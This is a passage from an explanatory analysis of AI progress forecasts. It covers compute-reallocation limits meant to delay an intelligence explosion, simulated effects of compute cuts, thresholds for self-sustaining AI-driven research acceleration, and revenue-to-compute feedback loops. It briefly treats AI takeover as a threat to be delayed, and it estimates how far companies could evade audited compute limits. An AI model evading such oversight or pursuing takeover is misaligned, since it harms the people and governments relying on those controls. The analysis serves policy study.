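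The second forecast comes from a proposal to slow AI down on purpose. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest that companies disclose how they use their compute, let auditors check these disclosures, and move some compute from research to serving customers and to safety work. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute to develop more capable models and another 2% to serve customers whose conversations become training data. They estimate that limiting such uses to 15% would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI extremely fast, by about a year. They call the estimate rough. They also think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking over, so they say governments should use the time to agree on something more lasting.

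A simple calculation also gives about a year. Cutting the share of compute used to develop better models from 66% to 15% reduces that compute by a factor of 4.4. If the company's total compute grows three- to fourfold a year, the 15% share becomes as large as the old 66% after 13 to 16 months. The company's research would then have roughly the compute it would otherwise have had a year earlier. If total compute grows more slowly, the delay is longer.

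The delay also depends on what counts as research on better models. Larsen and Dean include experiments, data preparation, training, and the AI agents that help with any of these, and they admit that the line is hard to draw. They argue in their full proposal that strict auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, a company with a limit of 15% could secretly use 21%, which is 40% more than the limit.

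The third forecast comes from a 2026 analysis that uses the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI research might become automated. It compares a company whose compute stays fixed with one that suddenly loses nine tenths of the compute it uses for experiments, AI researchers and training. The second company takes about six times as long to get from one level of AI ability to another, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times.

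The cut at first slows progress tenfold, because the company adds a tenth as much training as before. Progress then partly recovers as better methods make the remaining chips more useful. But the company now needs better methods than before to reach the same level of ability, and these are harder to find. If k is the factor by which the loss of compute slows discovery at a given level of methods, and φ is the exponent from Jones's equation, the slowdown settles at

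(k × 10^(1−φ))^(1/(2−φ))

Suppose discovery slows by a factor of 3.2. The total slowdown then depends on 1−φ, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find. The total is 3.8-fold if 1−φ is 0.2, as Jones found for computer chips. It rises to 5.6-fold if 1−φ is 1, and to 7.5-fold if 1−φ is 3, as for the whole US economy. So most of the forecast's range could come from uncertainty about 1−φ.

The result also depends on how the model treats old training. In many models, an AI's ability depends on all past training compute multiplied by the quality of today's methods. Each new method then improves training finished years ago, and a tenfold cut slows progress by only about half. In the 2026 analysis, a new method helps only with later training, which is more realistic. But the analysis also assumes that the company can keep improving its existing AI model forever. If a new design forces the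 company to start again, a tenfold cut slows progress more. A cut two years before AI can take over coding has a somewhat smaller effect, slowing progress about fivefold, because human researchers still matter more at that point.

### Progress that feeds itself

If AI does more of the research, progress might keep speeding up even without more chips or people. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration. To see whether it has begun, they multiply three numbers:

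- how strongly methods respond to research effort, which is the λ/(1−φ) that they put at about 1;
- how much research effort rises when models become more capable, which nobody has measured well;
- how much more capable models become when methods improve, which they put at 6.5 on a scale based on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1, so the second number has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means one more point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

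To estimate the actual increase, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In an Anthropic survey published in April 2026, the company's technical staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold. Averaging 15% per point would have taken a ninefold increase.

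The 9% is probably too high for that period. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and their own productivity is only part of research effort. If labour and compute count equally and σ is 1, making labour four times as productive only doubles research effort, an increase of 4.4% per point.

But the threshold is uncertain too. It falls if methods improve faster than the threefold a year that Cunningham and colleagues assume, for the same growth in research effort:

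| Yearly improvement in methods | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 6-fold | 9% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

The first two rows use Gundlach and colleagues' estimates for small and large models, and the last two use the higher estimates for recent years. With methods improving tenfold a year, a 9% gain per point would be enough. But research effort has probably also grown faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold again. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. We can't calculate which side of the threshold laboratories are on until they publish both growth rates for the same years.

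Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the quality of methods. In August 2025 a group of experts gave a median chance of 20% that its growth would triple by 2029, and a group of skilled general forecasters gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

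An acceleration might also be short. AI may quickly make one part of training much more efficient and then have little left to improve. For instance, software that uses half of a chip's capacity might be improved to use nearly all of it. Or AI may get much better at improving algorithms than at the work customers pay for. Research would then speed up, but the companies' income might not grow faster.

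### From revenue to chips

Revenue matters because better models attract customers, whose payments buy more compute and data, which make the next models better. Suppose an extra $1 billion of yearly revenue pays for compute that leads to another $500 million a year, which then leads to another $250 million, and so on. The total increase would approach $2 billion a year. If each extra $1 billion instead led to another $1.1 billion, revenue would keep growing even without further outside funding.

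Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their model but don't estimate its strength. With their figure of 6.5, and leaving out data, the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised a laboratory's revenue by more than about 15% and its compute grew at the same rate. If a laboratory's models gain 12 points a year, tripling revenue each year means 10% growth per point, and a tenfold increase means 21%. Typical laboratories have roughly tripled their revenue each year, which would be too slow to sustain the loop, but Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster and might be enough.

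This probably makes the loop look stronger than it is. Some revenue growth comes from customers who are only now learning to use AI, and would have happened without better models. Some comes from rivals' customers, which helps one laboratory but not the field. If all laboratories spend their new revenue on the same scarce chips, prices rise and their compute grows more slowly than their budgets. Opponents of data centres can also stop laboratories from turning revenue into compute. By mid-2026, American developers had cancelled $85 billion of data centre projects in three years, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

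The loop is still weak across the whole economy. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. One study estimated that chatbots are worth substantially more to their users than AI companies earn from them, so the companies may be able to charge more.

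So far laboratories have paid for most of their growth with investors' money. This makes the loop faster, because investors can pay for chips years before the customers arrive. It also makes the loop less reliable, because a good new model brings in more money only if investors expect it to earn a profit, and by the autumn of 2026 many lenders had become doubtful. Even with immediate funding, a new data centre takes a year or two to build, while a better research agent can start work as soon as it is trained.

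Revenue could also weaken a limit on research like the one Larsen and Dean propose. In their example, the share of compute that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. If enough customers are waiting, the company earns more and can buy more chips. Research gets a fixed share of the total, so the compute available for it grows too.
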